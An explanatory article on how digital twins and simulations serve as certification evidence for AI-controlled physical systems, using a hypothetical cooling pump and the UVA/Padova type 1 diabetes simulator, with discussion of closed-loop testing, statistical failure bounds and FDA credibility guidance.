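# Digital twins as evidence for certifying AI-controlled physical systems

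## Digital twins, closed-loop tests and what certification asks of them

A digital twin is a computer model of one particular physical system, kept up to date with data from that system. Engineers use it to predict what the system will do or to decide what to do with it. Early twins tracked wear in airframes and aircraft engines. Companies that build driverless cars, automated insulin devices, chemical plants and air traffic tools now also use twins, and simulators less closely tied to a real machine, to test control software trained on data. They then offer the results to regulators as evidence of safety. A computer can run thousands of these tests overnight without hurting anyone. But the tests are run on a model, and the regulator has to approve the real machine.

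All of these are cyber-physical systems, meaning machines or processes in which software senses and acts on the physical world. The definitions here use an invented example, a pump that pushes cooling water through a small plant. Sensors measure the flow, the motor temperature and the pressure on either side of the pump. Once a second, a neural network reads these measurements and sets the motor speed, using rules it learned from operating records and trial runs. It should hold the flow near a target, and it must never let the inlet pressure fall so low that the water boils into bubbles. Engineers call this cavitation, and it erodes the impeller, the spinning wheel that drives the water. Below, a run means one hour of operation, and a failure means cavitation during that hour.

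### Model, shadow and twin

Much of the argument over what counts as a "digital twin" concerns which way the data flow. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling & Simulation in Digital Twins* (Zech and David, 2026) uses a three-level scheme from Kritzinger and colleagues. In a digital model, people transfer data by hand in both directions. For example, an engineer types last month's pressures into a pump simulation, reads the output and adjusts the pump. In a digital shadow, sensors feed the simulation automatically, but a person still has to apply any conclusion to the pump. In a digital twin, the return path is automatic too, so the simulation can slow the motor when it predicts cavitation.

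The US National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) defines a twin more broadly, as "a set of virtual information constructs" that imitates how a natural, engineered or social system is built and behaves. The twin takes in new data as its physical counterpart changes, can make predictions, and "informs decisions that realize value". Information has to flow both ways, but the return path may go through a person. A simulation that advises the shift operator to slow the pump is therefore a twin under the National Academies' definition but only a shadow under Kritzinger's.

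An earlier review found that fewer than one in ten studies of digital twins demonstrated any feedback from the virtual side to the physical side (cited in Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026, *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins*). Much of what is called a digital twin is a digital shadow or a plain model.

For a certifier, the label matters less than what data the simulation receives and whether it can control the machine. A simulation built from design drawings describes a new pump of that type, while one that takes in last week's readings from a particular pump can reflect its worn impeller. Pikner, Malayjerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Driving Validation and Verification Using Digital Twins*, make the same distinction between a product as it could be and a product as it is. Once the simulation can slow the motor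 by itself, its errors become faults of the pump, so the certifier has to judge it as a component as well as a test instrument.

The simulation can rest on physics, on data or on both. Physics gives a good start here: for a given impeller and pipework, flow rises roughly in proportion to motor speed, and the pressure rise across the pump roughly with the square of the speed. These laws do not cover the sludge in this plant's pipes. A hybrid model joins the physical equations to a component learned from data, for instance:

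pressure rise = physics formula (speed, flow) + learned correction (speed, flow, hours in service)

The learned correction will be accurate at ordinary speeds, where records are plentiful. Operators avoid running near cavitation, so there are few records there, and the correction is least accurate in the region that matters most for safety.

A twin can also use physical simulation and machine learning in sequence. Zech and David describe a twin of a port structure in which a detailed physical simulation, too slow to run live, generated training data for a neural network. The network then predicts the structure's behaviour from sensor readings in real time, but its predictions carry over any errors in the simulation and add fitting errors.

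### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In the simplest test of the pump controller, engineers feed it a recording of sensor readings and compare the speeds it sets with the speeds a good controller would have set. This requires no simulation. It is an open-loop test because the controller's output has no effect on the next reading. In a closed-loop simulation, the output affects later readings. If the controller lowers the speed, the simulated flow falls, and the next reading shows the lower flow.

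A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose the controller has a slight bias that adds an error *e* to the flow every second, while the rest of the loop removes a twentieth of whatever deviation has built up. After many seconds the deviation settles at

*e* + 0.95*e* + 0.95²*e* + … = *e* / (1 − 0.95) = 20*e*

The open-loop test reports *e*. If nothing in the loop corrects the deviation, it grows without limit, and the open-loop test still reports *e*.

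Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, found this pattern in three neural networks that steer a car from camera images. They compared the networks' steering errors on fixed image sequences (open loop) with their driving in a commercial simulator (closed loop), using more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation. Large open-loop errors always went with severe closed-loop safety violations, but many closed-loop violations came from errors that were too small to stand out in individual images and accumulated as the car drifted. They also looked for conditions in which open-loop testing could replace closed-loop testing, and found none where the two agreed with a probability above 71%. Passing an open-loop test is therefore weak evidence, and closed-loop testing requires either the real machine or a model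 of it that responds to the controller.

### From model-in-the-loop to the real machine

Engineers usually run closed-loop tests in a customary order, replacing simulated parts with real ones as they go.

| Step | What is real | Faults it can expose in the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Nothing; even the controller is still a design model | A control strategy that cannot hold the flow, or that drops the inlet pressure too far when demand jumps |
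| Software-in-the-loop | The controller's code, on an ordinary computer | Coding slips, wrong units, rounding errors, a network that behaves differently after conversion to deployable code |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The control computer and its connections | Late responses, an overloaded processor, swapped or misread signals, a bad reaction to a broken sensor |
| Real machine | Everything | Whatever the simulation left out, such as air in the pipes, vibration or a drifting sensor |

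Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects a real control computer to a simulated machine. The simulated pump computes an inlet pressure, and electronics turn that number into the voltage a real sensor would have produced. The control computer responds with a motor command, which the electronics feed back into the simulation. The whole loop must keep pace with real time, or the test will hide the timing faults it is meant to reveal. Pikner and colleagues describe this kind of test for a driverless shuttle at Tallinn University of Technology. Their simulation includes the shuttle's internal data network as well as its motion, and a gateway connects a physical control unit to that network while the simulated shuttle drives itself along a virtual street. Engineers can switch off the simulated steering unit, which stops the virtual wheels from turning, and so study faults that would be too dangerous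 to cause in traffic.

Some tests combine real and simulated parts. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which sets rules for approving driver-assistance systems, defines a "vehicle-in-the-loop" test, in which a real car on a track or test bed reacts to virtual surroundings. The equivalent for the pump would be a bench test with real water and simulated demand.

Every fully simulated step tests the controller against the same model of the water. If the model omits the air that collects in a high bend of the pipe, a controller that cannot cope with air will still pass when tested as a design, as code and on its own computer. These passes are good evidence about the software and electronics, but no evidence about how the controller handles air.

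Virtual commissioning uses these same tests before the plant starts up. Engineers connect the plant's control system to a simulated plant and tune the speed limits, alarms and start-up sequence there.

State estimation runs the model alongside the operating pump to infer quantities that no sensor measures, such as the gap between impeller and casing. Each second, the estimator predicts the outlet pressure, compares the prediction with the reading, and adjusts its estimate of the gap in proportion to the difference. Chen and colleagues call this kind of work online, and work such as calibration and training offline. The estimate can also serve as safety evidence, but it covers only the present condition of one pump, and drift in the pressure sensor can look just like wear.

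### What a certifier decides

A certifier decides whether a stated system meets stated requirements within its operating domain, not whether it is safe in general. The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the makers designed the system to work and the rules permit it to. Under UN Regulation 171, for instance, the authority must approve a vehicle type that meets the regulation's requirements. For the pump, the question might be whether cavitation will occur in fewer than one operating hour in a million when the water is between 5 and 40 degrees and demand changes no faster than a given rate. The builder can answer with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence behind each claim.

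If some of that evidence comes from a simulation, the certifier must judge the simulation as well, and vehicle regulators now ask for a formal credibility assessment of it. It is not obvious that the certifier can judge the simulation and the AI-controlled system separately. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) sets out an assurance argument for a digital twin of UK airspace. It assumes that one can assure the twin separately from each AI agent that works with it, but allows that running the two as a single system may require a separate case for each.

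Test evidence can also become outdated. If engineers retrain the pump's network or fit a new impeller, the old tests no longer describe the pump in use. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) raises this objection to certificates based on a single assessment before deployment. It proposes tying each safety claim to its evidence and to the assumptions under which that evidence stays valid, so that data from operation can strengthen or overturn the claim.

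Verification and validation can refer to either the simulation or the machine, and writers switch between the two uses. For a simulation, the National Academies take verification to mean checking that the code solves the model's equations correctly, and validation to mean establishing how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended uses. An engineer verifies a pump simulation by halving its time step and checking that the predicted pressures barely change, and validates it by comparing those predictions with gauge readings from a real pump. The intended use matters because a model that predicts the pump's monthly electricity bill to within 1% may be useless for predicting cavitation, which can set in within a fraction of a second. For the machine itself, Pikner and colleagues give the usual definitions: verification means checking whether the builder built the system right,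 and validation means checking whether it was the right system for the task.

The other pair is aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is variation inherent in the world, such as hour-to-hour swings in demand for cooling water. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Suppose the engineers are 95% sure that friction in the inlet pipe is low enough to rule out cavitation, and that if they are wrong the pump will cavitate on one hot day in five. The chance of cavitation on a given hot day is then 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 in 100. A second pump, whose friction is well known, has the same chance because it cavitates at random on one hot day in a hundred. Measuring the pipe would largely settle whether the first pump can cavitate, but it would not reduce the uncertainty about the second. If the simulation of the first pump contains only the engineers'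 best guess for the friction, even ten million runs will show no cavitation. Under UN Regulation 171, manufacturers should try to keep the two kinds apart when they report how uncertain their simulation results are.

### The argument and its limit

Every safety claim that rests on simulation has the same skeleton:

1. The system behaved safely in the model.
2. The model is accurate enough for this use.
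3. Therefore the real system will behave safely.

Builders can produce as much evidence that a system behaves safely in its digital twin as their computers allow, but they need the real machine to show that the twin is accurate. A short calculation shows how much the simulated evidence can establish by itself.

Draw an operating hour at random from the conditions the pump will really face, and run that hour both on the real pump and in the twin, from the same starting state and with the same inputs. Call this a paired test. Let p_real be the chance that the real pump fails and p_sim the chance that the simulated one does. Let d be the chance that reality fails where the twin does not. Any real failure either coincides with a simulated failure or does not. The coincident ones cannot be more frequent than simulated failures as a whole, and the rest have probability d by definition. So

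p_real ≤ p_sim + d

The two sides of this inequality differ by q, the chance of a false alarm, in which the twin fails and the real pump does not. The exact relation is p_real = p_sim + d − q.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for a small p gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n runs without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. Drug regulators also use the rule, which, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, gives the upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in the trials experienced.

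Ten million simulated runs without a failure therefore give an upper bound on p_sim of about 3 in 10 million. If 3,000 paired tests, drawn at random from real operation, include no case where the pump failed and the twin did not, the upper bound on d is about 1 in 1,000.

| Clean simulated runs | Paired tests without such a disagreement | Sum of the limits on p_sim and d |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3,000 | 1.0003 in 1,000 |
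| 1 billion | 3,000 | 1.000003 in 1,000 |
| 10 million | 3 million | 1.3 in 1 million |

A hundredfold increase in simulation changes the fourth decimal place. A pump that runs around the clock and fails once every 1,000 hours fails about every six weeks, which no plant owner would accept.

If the simulated pump never failed in the paired tests, and the real pump never failed where the simulated one did not, then the real pump did not fail at all. The builder therefore has 3,000 real runs without a failure, and the rule of three turns those into a limit of 1 in 1,000 without any simulation. The combined figure is slightly weaker because it needs two statistical limits to hold at once, and two limits at 95% confidence guarantee only 90% together. Restoring 95% overall means setting each at 97.5%, which raises the total to about 1.2 in 1,000.

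d is also not a simple measure of a twin's quality. If a pump fails purely at random in one hour out of 1,000, a perfect twin will have the same failure rate, but its failures will be independent of the pump's, so the two will almost never fail in the same hour. d is then about 1 in 1,000, and the bound is twice the true failure rate. Paired tests are most informative about a twin when the starting state and inputs largely determine what happens next.

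Comparing overall failure rates instead of individual runs doesn't fully avoid this problem. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) divides the gap between simulated and real failure-rate estimates for driverless cars into sampling error in the simulation, sampling error on the road, and the simulator's bias. Extra simulated runs reduce only the first.

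In their illustrative example, 500 road scenarios produce 17 near-misses (3.4%) and 2,000 simulated scenarios produce 45 (2.25%). To pass, the simulator needs 95% confidence that the two rates are within 2 percentage points of each other, but the confidence is only 83%. Doubling the simulation to 4,000 scenarios, which produce 102 near-misses, raises confidence to 91%. The simulator still fails, and it passes only after its makers improve it. Most of the gain from 83% to 91% comes from the simulated rate rising to 2.55%. If the rate had stayed at 2.25%, confidence would have been about 84%.

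That example works because near-misses are common. As Zhao and colleagues point out, when failures are very rare, a small real sample will generally contain none. A simulator that cannot produce the failure will also show none, so the two rates will match. Matching rates can also hide different failures. In the notation above, p_real equals p_sim whenever d equals q, however large they are, so a twin that raises one false alarm for every real failure it misses would score perfectly on this measure.

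The number of clean runs also depends on how well the simulator can reveal failures. *SimFusion* (2026) combines simulators of different fidelity to test automated driving systems. In its experiments, a low-fidelity simulator ran the most tests and found the fewest failures, while a detailed one ran far fewer tests and found more. The rule of three does not apply to these results, because the tests were chosen to find failures rather than drawn at random from traffic. They do show that a simulator can produce many clean runs because it is poor at revealing failures. Importance sampling, which draws dangerous situations more often and corrects for this, can estimate p_sim from far fewer runs, but it does not change d.

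### What lets checked cases speak for unchecked ones

In one setting, simulation can strengthen the evidence without any claim that its physics is accurate. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) estimates the average score of a robot arm that picks up objects. It averages the scores from many simulated trials, then adds the average difference between real and simulated scores in a smaller set of paired trials. This correction removes the simulator's bias, however large. If the simulator predicts well which objects will cause trouble, the differences vary less than the real scores do, and the estimate becomes more precise.

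In one study, the 90% confidence interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16 when up to 700 simulated trials were added to 60 paired trials, with a correlation of 0.72 between real and simulated scores. By the study's measure of savings, matching that result with hardware alone would have taken over 25% more effort. Beyond a certain number of simulated trials, the interval stopped shrinking because the paired trials limited how narrow it could get. Simulation did not help in a set of tests where the correlation was about zero.

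The method requires the real and simulated cases to come from the same population. The team approximated this by filtering about 2,100 digital objects for similarity to about 120 real ones, so even this method relies on an assumption. The gain also depends on variation in the real outcomes. If 3,000 real runs contain no failures, their scores are all identical, and there is no variation for a simulator to explain.

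For rare failures, the extra weight has to come from assumptions, and the most credible ones come from physics. Suppose the engineers can show from the boiling point of water that no plausible error in their pump model could hide cavitation while the water is below 35 degrees. Suppose also that the water exceeds 35 degrees in only one operating hour in 500. The twin can then miss a failure only in those hot hours. If the engineers draw all 3,000 paired tests at random from hot hours and find no missed failure, d is at most 1/500 × 1/1,000, or 2 in a million. Adding the limit on p_sim gives 2.3 in a million, over 400 times better than before with the same number of real tests. The simulation now provides the evidence for the cool hours, in which nobody tested the pump. But the whole improvement depends on the claim about cool water, and would be lost if a pocket of air caused cavitation at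 20 degrees.

The other common assumption is smoothness, meaning that the model's error can change only by a limited amount between nearby operating conditions. This lets a finite set of checks cover a continuous range. Suppose the engineers compare predicted and measured pressure at intervals of 100 revolutions per minute (rpm), and know that the model's error cannot change by more than 0.001 bar per rpm. Every untested speed within the range is at most 50 rpm from a tested one, so the error there can exceed the error at the nearest tested speed by at most 0.05 bar.

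Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, generalise this reasoning to systems with several variables and random disturbances. They cover the range of possible states with small balls, compare a simple mathematical model with a detailed simulator at the centre of each, and average many simulator runs to smooth out the noise. Their limit on the gap at any state is a function fitted to lie above the measured gaps, plus the radius of the balls times a constant for how fast things can change, plus an allowance for the averaging. When they applied a controller from earlier work that ignored randomness, a simulated wheeled robot hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 runs. The confidence level they state appears to hold for one tested point at a time, and a guarantee for all points together would need a further allowance that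 grows with the number of points. They also use the detailed simulator to stand in for reality, so the gap between the simulator and hardware remains unmeasured.

*Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) includes hardware tests. Controllers that had passed verification in a simulation widened to allow for its measured gap from reality then ran successfully on small laboratory robots and a four-legged robot. These results are encouraging about the method, but they cannot establish a low failure rate any better than other failure-free runs can.

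The smoothness assumption is also least reliable near cavitation, where a certifier most needs it. Until cavitation starts, the pump's pressure changes gradually with speed, and the gap between the model and the real pump probably does too. Once it starts, the pressure can collapse over a small change in speed, and a constant estimated from running without cavitation will be far too small. The engineers would need separate evidence of where cavitation starts, and some of it would have to come from a real pump running close to that point.

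## Simulated patients in place of animal trials for automated insulin delivery

For an insulin controller, the unsafe region is low blood glucose. People with type 1 diabetes have lost the pancreatic cells that make insulin, the hormone that lets tissues take up glucose, so they have to take insulin for life. If they take too little, their blood glucose stays high and over the years damages the eyes, kidneys and heart. Too much insulin can push glucose below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), which can be dangerous because the brain has only a few minutes' fuel in reserve. An artificial pancreas is designed to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, using a control algorithm that adjusts an insulin pump based on readings from a sensor under the skin.

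Developers traditionally tested insulin-delivery algorithms on animals before trying them on people. In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a computer simulator from the Universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for those animal trials. Three months later the agency permitted a human trial of a controller whose safety and effectiveness the developers had tested only in simulation. Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues (2009), in *In Silico Preclinical Trials*, argued that a large simulated population reflects the differences between people better than a small group of animals, and that simulation lets testers try a controller under extreme conditions. But they called simulation "only a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials". They also thought it premature to speak of FDA approval, since the agency had accepted the simulator only for certain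 preclinical experiments, though some later papers call it "FDA-approved".

The simulator contains 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. None is a digital twin, because none represents a particular person or receives data from one.

### The equations inside a virtual patient

The model divides the body into compartments, which are pools whose contents it treats as well mixed. Glucose has two. One is the blood plasma together with tissues that exchange glucose with it quickly, and the other is slower tissue such as muscle and fat. If *G* is the amount of glucose in the first and *T* the amount in the second, then in simplified form:

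change in *G* = liver output + glucose from food − use by brain and red blood cells − loss in urine − *k*₁*G* + *k*₂*T*

change in *T* = *k*₁*G* − *k*₂*T* − use by muscle and fat

The brain and red blood cells use glucose at a constant rate, and the kidneys remove it only above a threshold. Insulin acts on the other two flows:

liver output = *a* − *bG* − *cY*

use by muscle and fat = (*V*₀ + *V*₁*X*) × *T* / (*K* + *T*)

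*X* and *Y* are the delayed effects of insulin on muscle and on the liver. *X* follows the level of insulin in the blood, *I*, measured against its resting level, *I*₀:

change in *X* = *p*(*I* − *I*₀ − *X*)

When insulin in the blood jumps to a new level, *X* closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each minute. The effect of a dose therefore builds slowly and continues after the insulin in the blood has fallen. The model has 26 free parameters. The most important are *c* and *V*₁, which set how strongly each patient responds to insulin.

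Insulin from the pump enters a pool under the skin, where clustered molecules break up into single ones. Both forms enter the blood at different rates, and the insulin then moves between the blood and liver and breaks down. Food in the stomach passes from a solid pool to a liquid one, then to the gut and the blood. The stomach's emptying rate depends on how much food it still holds.

The simulator must also model the sensor, because sensors sit in the fluid between cells, where glucose levels lag behind those in the blood. If the lag is ten minutes and blood glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, a sensor reading of 85 mg/dL means a blood level of about 65. Real sensor errors also persist from one reading to the next, so a controller cannot remove them just by averaging. The simulator adds the lag, a calibration error and persistent noise. Kovatchev and colleagues compared the resulting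 errors with those of 56 real sensors in 28 patients. Errors above 30 mg/dL in either direction made up 2.3% of the real readings and 2.8% of the simulated ones, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the distributions. The comparison covered the size of the errors but not how long they lasted.

### One meal through the loop

Suppose a virtual adult starts with a blood glucose of 120 mg/dL and eats 50 grams of carbohydrate. In the 2013 version of the simulator, the average virtual adult needs one unit of insulin for every 15.9 grams, so if the meal is entered in advance, the controller orders about 3.1 units. The pump model delivers them in small pulses under the skin. As food leaves the stomach, blood glucose rises before most of the insulin has reached the blood. The sensor model's readings lag behind this rise and contain some error. The controller computes a new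 dose from the latest reading, the pump delivers it, and the cycle repeats.

Meanwhile the first dose reaches the blood. *X* and *Y* grow, the liver releases less glucose, and muscle takes up more. In *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) give the rule they used to set each virtual patient's ideal dose. For this adult, the ideal dose produces a glucose peak between 160 and 200 mg/dL and a level between 102 and 132 after three hours, with no reading below 90 in between.

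A controller that reacts too strongly to a glucose peak can give too much insulin, because earlier doses have yet to take full effect and the pump cannot remove insulin. Kovatchev and colleagues showed this with a common type of controller that sets the dose from the current error, the accumulated error and the rate of change. It caused low blood glucose in a virtual patient a few hours after meals, as researchers had also seen in real patients. A controller that predicted glucose from a model and was notified of each meal generally avoided these lows. The comparison used only one tuning of the first controller, and another might have done better.

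The developers also simulated a jammed pump emptying its full 300-unit reservoir at top speed, a test no ethics board would allow in a person. Glucose fell from 110 to 70 mg/dL in 37.5 minutes in a virtual patient who was highly sensitive to insulin, while the same drop took over two hours in a very insensitive one. An engineer could use such figures to decide how quickly an alarm must sound, provided the model predicts falling glucose accurately.

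### Virtual patients drawn from measured people

A glucose curve alone cannot determine 26 parameters, because different combinations of stomach, liver and muscle activity can produce much the same curve. The developers also needed data on the separate flows of glucose into and out of the blood. Visentin, whose doctoral thesis tests and extends the simulator, describes the study that supplied them. Researchers gave 204 people without diabetes a meal containing a glucose tracer and infused two more tracers into their veins. The tracers let the researchers estimate how fast glucose arrived from food, how much the liver released and how much the tissues used.

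Fitting the model to each person gave 204 sets of parameters. The developers used these sets to calculate the average of each parameter and how the parameters vary together, then randomly drew new sets, each representing one virtual patient. Drawing the parameters jointly matters because independent draws could combine traits that rarely occur together in one person.

No comparable measurements of people with type 1 diabetes existed at the time. The developers replaced natural insulin secretion with absorption from a pump. They also shifted some averages, for example by raising the liver's resting glucose output, but kept the variation found in people without diabetes. They made the virtual children more sensitive to insulin than the adults on average, and the adolescents less sensitive, but the variation among the children still came from healthy adults.

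The virtual population is also small for finding rare patients. Even if its distribution were exactly right, a controller that harmed none of 100 virtual adults could still harm up to about 3% of real ones, the upper limit given by the rule of three at 95% confidence. The 2013 version discards virtual patients too far from the average because some in the original version were physiologically implausible. That filter may also remove unusual but possible patients, whom a safety test needs to include.

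### Comparisons with real patients

Before the first human trial, the developers checked that the virtual population reproduced the range of insulin responses seen in patients. They also compared simulated glucose curves with records from children in a sensor trial and from adults in whom doctors had induced moderate hypoglycemia.

In *Multinational study of subcutaneous model-predictive closed-loop control in type 1 diabetes mellitus*, Cobelli, Maran and colleagues (2010) took a controller designed entirely in simulation and tested it on 20 adults in the United States, Italy and France. Each adult spent two 22-hour sessions in hospital. In one, the patient set the insulin doses under a doctor's supervision, and in the other the controller set them for 14.5 hours. With the controller, episodes of low blood glucose at night fell from 23 to 5, and the share of the night spent between 70 and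 140 mg/dL rose from 64% to 78%. So the design worked in people, at least for one supervised night each. The trial did not measure how closely the virtual patients resembled real ones.

Visentin later measured this in 24 adults from hospitals in Virginia, Padova and Montpellier, each studied twice. For each of 96 series of glucose readings taken after a meal, Visentin gave the 100 virtual adults the same food and insulin as the real patient, then selected the one whose glucose curve best matched the patient's.

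| | Real patients | 2008 version | 2013 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-glucose readings matched acceptably | – | 40.7% | 86.4% |
| Episodes of low glucose | 37 | 19 | 32 |
| Share of time below 70 mg/dL | 4.0% | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| Episodes of high glucose | 72 | 61 | 67 |

At normal and high glucose, both versions matched over 99% of readings. The version that the FDA accepted in 2008 was much worse at low glucose, and it erred in the dangerous direction, producing about half as many lows as the real patients had. The missing lows are missed failures, the quantity *d* in the inequality for the cooling pump. The 2013 version produced somewhat fewer low-glucose episodes than the real patients had, but its simulated patients spent more time low.

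Choosing the best of 100 candidates also makes this a lenient test. A good score means that the virtual population contains someone who responds to that meal as each patient did, but the simulator may still be unable to predict a given patient's response. No single virtual adult could match the same person's responses to both dinner and breakfast. The ratio used to set meal doses differed by an average of 67% between the chosen matches and the real patients, partly because the patients' own ratios were poorly chosen.

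The 2013 version simulated low glucose better because Dalla Man and colleagues made insulin act more strongly as glucose falls below a patient's resting level. They also added glucagon, a hormone that makes the liver release glucose. The team stated that the FDA had accepted both versions only for a single-meal scenario. The model's parameters stayed fixed all day, so simulations of several meals would not be realistic.

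Visentin fitted the model to 47 patients who ate three meals during each 23-hour session. The model fitted well only when digestion could differ between meals and insulin sensitivity could differ between breakfast and the rest of the day. *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal* (Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues, 2018) describes a version with such daily variation, including the overnight rise in glucose that many patients have. This version extended the simulator's stated domain from one meal to one day. According to *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* (2020), the FDA has also accepted the simulator in place of preclinical trials for some work on new insulins and glucose sensors.

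### Exercise, illness and missed doses

The 47 patients also exercised on the afternoon of each session, but Visentin had to leave the exercise out because the simulator had no equations for it. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* (2022) still lists physical activity as missing, so it uses a rival simulator. Resalat and colleagues built that simulator in *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* (2019), using data from 20 patients who followed different schedules of meals and aerobic exercise. They checked it by comparing the same 20 patients with their virtual copies on time in the target range, which is weaker evidence than a test on new people.

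Illness and stress raise glucose partly through hormones such as cortisol and epinephrine. The published equations include insulin and, since 2013, glucagon, but not cortisol or epinephrine. Visentin describes the other hormones' effect as modest in normal regulation, but an infection can raise a patient's need for insulin considerably. A tester can imitate illness by making a virtual patient less sensitive to insulin, but has to guess how much less and for how long.

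The simulator's equations can handle a meal without insulin if the tester schedules one, but they do not model how often people forget a dose, misjudge a meal or take a second dose out of impatience. In *Validation of the UVA Simulation Replay Methodology Using Clinical Data*, Villa-Tamayo, Colmegna and Breton addressed the narrow range of behaviour in existing simulators with a method that replays patients' recorded data under a changed treatment, and tested it by reproducing a randomized trial. Replay narrows the gap because the recorded data already include people's lapses, but those data cannot show how the same people would behave once a new controller had changed their habits.

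### Neural networks as controllers

The controllers in the early trials computed each dose by solving an optimisation problem, which may take more processing power than a small pump has. Researchers at the University of Virginia tested a neural network as a less demanding alternative to their existing algorithm in a randomized crossover trial. The record in Veeva's *Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)* lists 15 participants, who used each algorithm for 18 hours and knew which one they were using. They stayed in a supervised hotel, according to the entry on trials.co. The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* reports that time in the target range was almost identical for the two algorithms and that the network needed far less computation.

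That is good evidence that the network is a workable replacement under supervision, but weak evidence about rare harm. Fifteen people for 18 hours each makes 270 hours. Even if no dangerous event had occurred in that time, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate at about one in 90 hours. The true limit would be higher because hours from the same person are not independent.

Pryor and colleagues later tested a smaller network, in a trial summarised in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (2026). It needed 11 kilobytes of storage, compared with about 3,500 for the previous version. Six adults used it in ordinary life for a week without announcing their meals. Their glucose was in range 67.7% of the time and below 70 mg/dL 1.6% of the time. In a dose-by-dose comparison, 99% of the network's small doses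 were within about 0.03 units of the original algorithm's, and no deviations occurred while glucose was below 70. This comparison was an open-loop test, so it cannot show whether small differences add up. The week of real use did test that, but in only six people.

### Twins of individual patients

In 2025 Kovatchev and colleagues published a trial in which simulation was part of the treatment. *Digital Twin Technology Enhances Blood Sugar Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Myshko, 2025) describes a six-month study of 72 people who paired automated insulin delivery with a simulation in the cloud. Each person had a digital twin matched to their metabolism, which the system used to optimise the device's settings every two weeks. Patients could also test a change on the twin before making it, such as a different overnight insulin rate, according to the University of Virginia's announcement of the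 results.

Average time in range rose from 72% to 77%, according to the University of Virginia's *CDT Researchers Find the Future of Diabetes Management Isn't Automation* (2026). HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months, fell from 6.8% to 6.6%, and it fell more in people who started higher. The trial was randomized, but these are before-and-after figures, and people often manage their diabetes more carefully during a study. Time in range also doesn't distinguish highs from lows, so a five-point rise does not establish that lows became rarer.

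A twin that recommends settings has to predict the effect of a dose the patient has not taken. According to *Forecasting accuracy is not enough* (2026), a neural network can forecast glucose accurately and still be unfit for this. People usually take insulin just before they eat, so in their records large doses often come shortly before rising glucose. A network could use that pattern to forecast ordinary days well, but then wrongly predict that extra insulin without extra food will raise glucose. Physiological equations rule out this error because insulin can only lower glucose in them, but a network has to be tested for it separately.

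### How much validation a decision needs

In November 2023, more than fifteen years after it accepted the simulator, the FDA published its general recommendations for judging such models, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*. The document sets out a risk-based method and draws on V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). A manufacturer first states the question it wants to answer and the model's context of use. *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, 2024) defines context of use as the model's role and scope in answering the question.

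The manufacturer then rates the risk of relying on the model. This risk depends on the model's influence (how much the decision rests on it rather than on other evidence) and on the consequence of a wrong decision. If a company uses simulated patients to choose between two controller settings, and will test the chosen one in hospital anyway, a modest comparison with real glucose curves may be enough. If the same simulations were the only evidence that children could use the device unsupervised at home, the company would have to show that the model closely matches data from children, at low glucose and over many days.

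The guidance covers "physics-based, mechanistic, or other first principles-based models". The FDA's page on its *Credibility of Computational Models Program* states that the guidance "does not apply to standalone machine learning or artificial intelligence-based models". For hybrid models, Pathmanathan's slides place only the first-principles components in scope. A company that tests a neural-network controller on the UVA/Padova simulator can therefore use the guidance to defend the simulator, but it would have to justify virtual patients made entirely of neural networks some other way.

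In January 2025 the FDA proposed a framework for AI models that support decisions about drugs. According to Mondaq's *FDA Proposes Framework to Assess AI Model Output Credibility*, the framework rates risk by the same two factors, influence and consequence, defined much as above. The draft covers learned models but does not apply to devices. In April 2026 the FDA's website still listed the November 2023 text as the final guidance for devices.

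Under this later method, the simulation's influence on the 2008 decision was very high because it supplied all the preclinical evidence. The decision's consequence was limited because the FDA was deciding only whether a small group of adults could try the controller in a supervised trial. The FDA accepted the simulator in place of animal trials as a way to find unstable or ineffective controllers before anyone wore one. The simulator understated lows, which could have been fatal in a home device with no further testing. In hospital, staff could see a low coming and treat it. During the sessions Visentin analysed, they drew blood every 30 minutes after meals, and every 15 minutes when a low had begun or seemed close.

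Researchers moved on to multi-day trials outside hospital only after such sessions had gone well. Dalla Man and colleagues also used closed-loop trials to improve the simulator. They lowered the virtual patients' average resting glucose from 140 to 120 mg/dL because patients in recent trials had targets of about 120, and they checked their model of injected glucagon against data from another trial.

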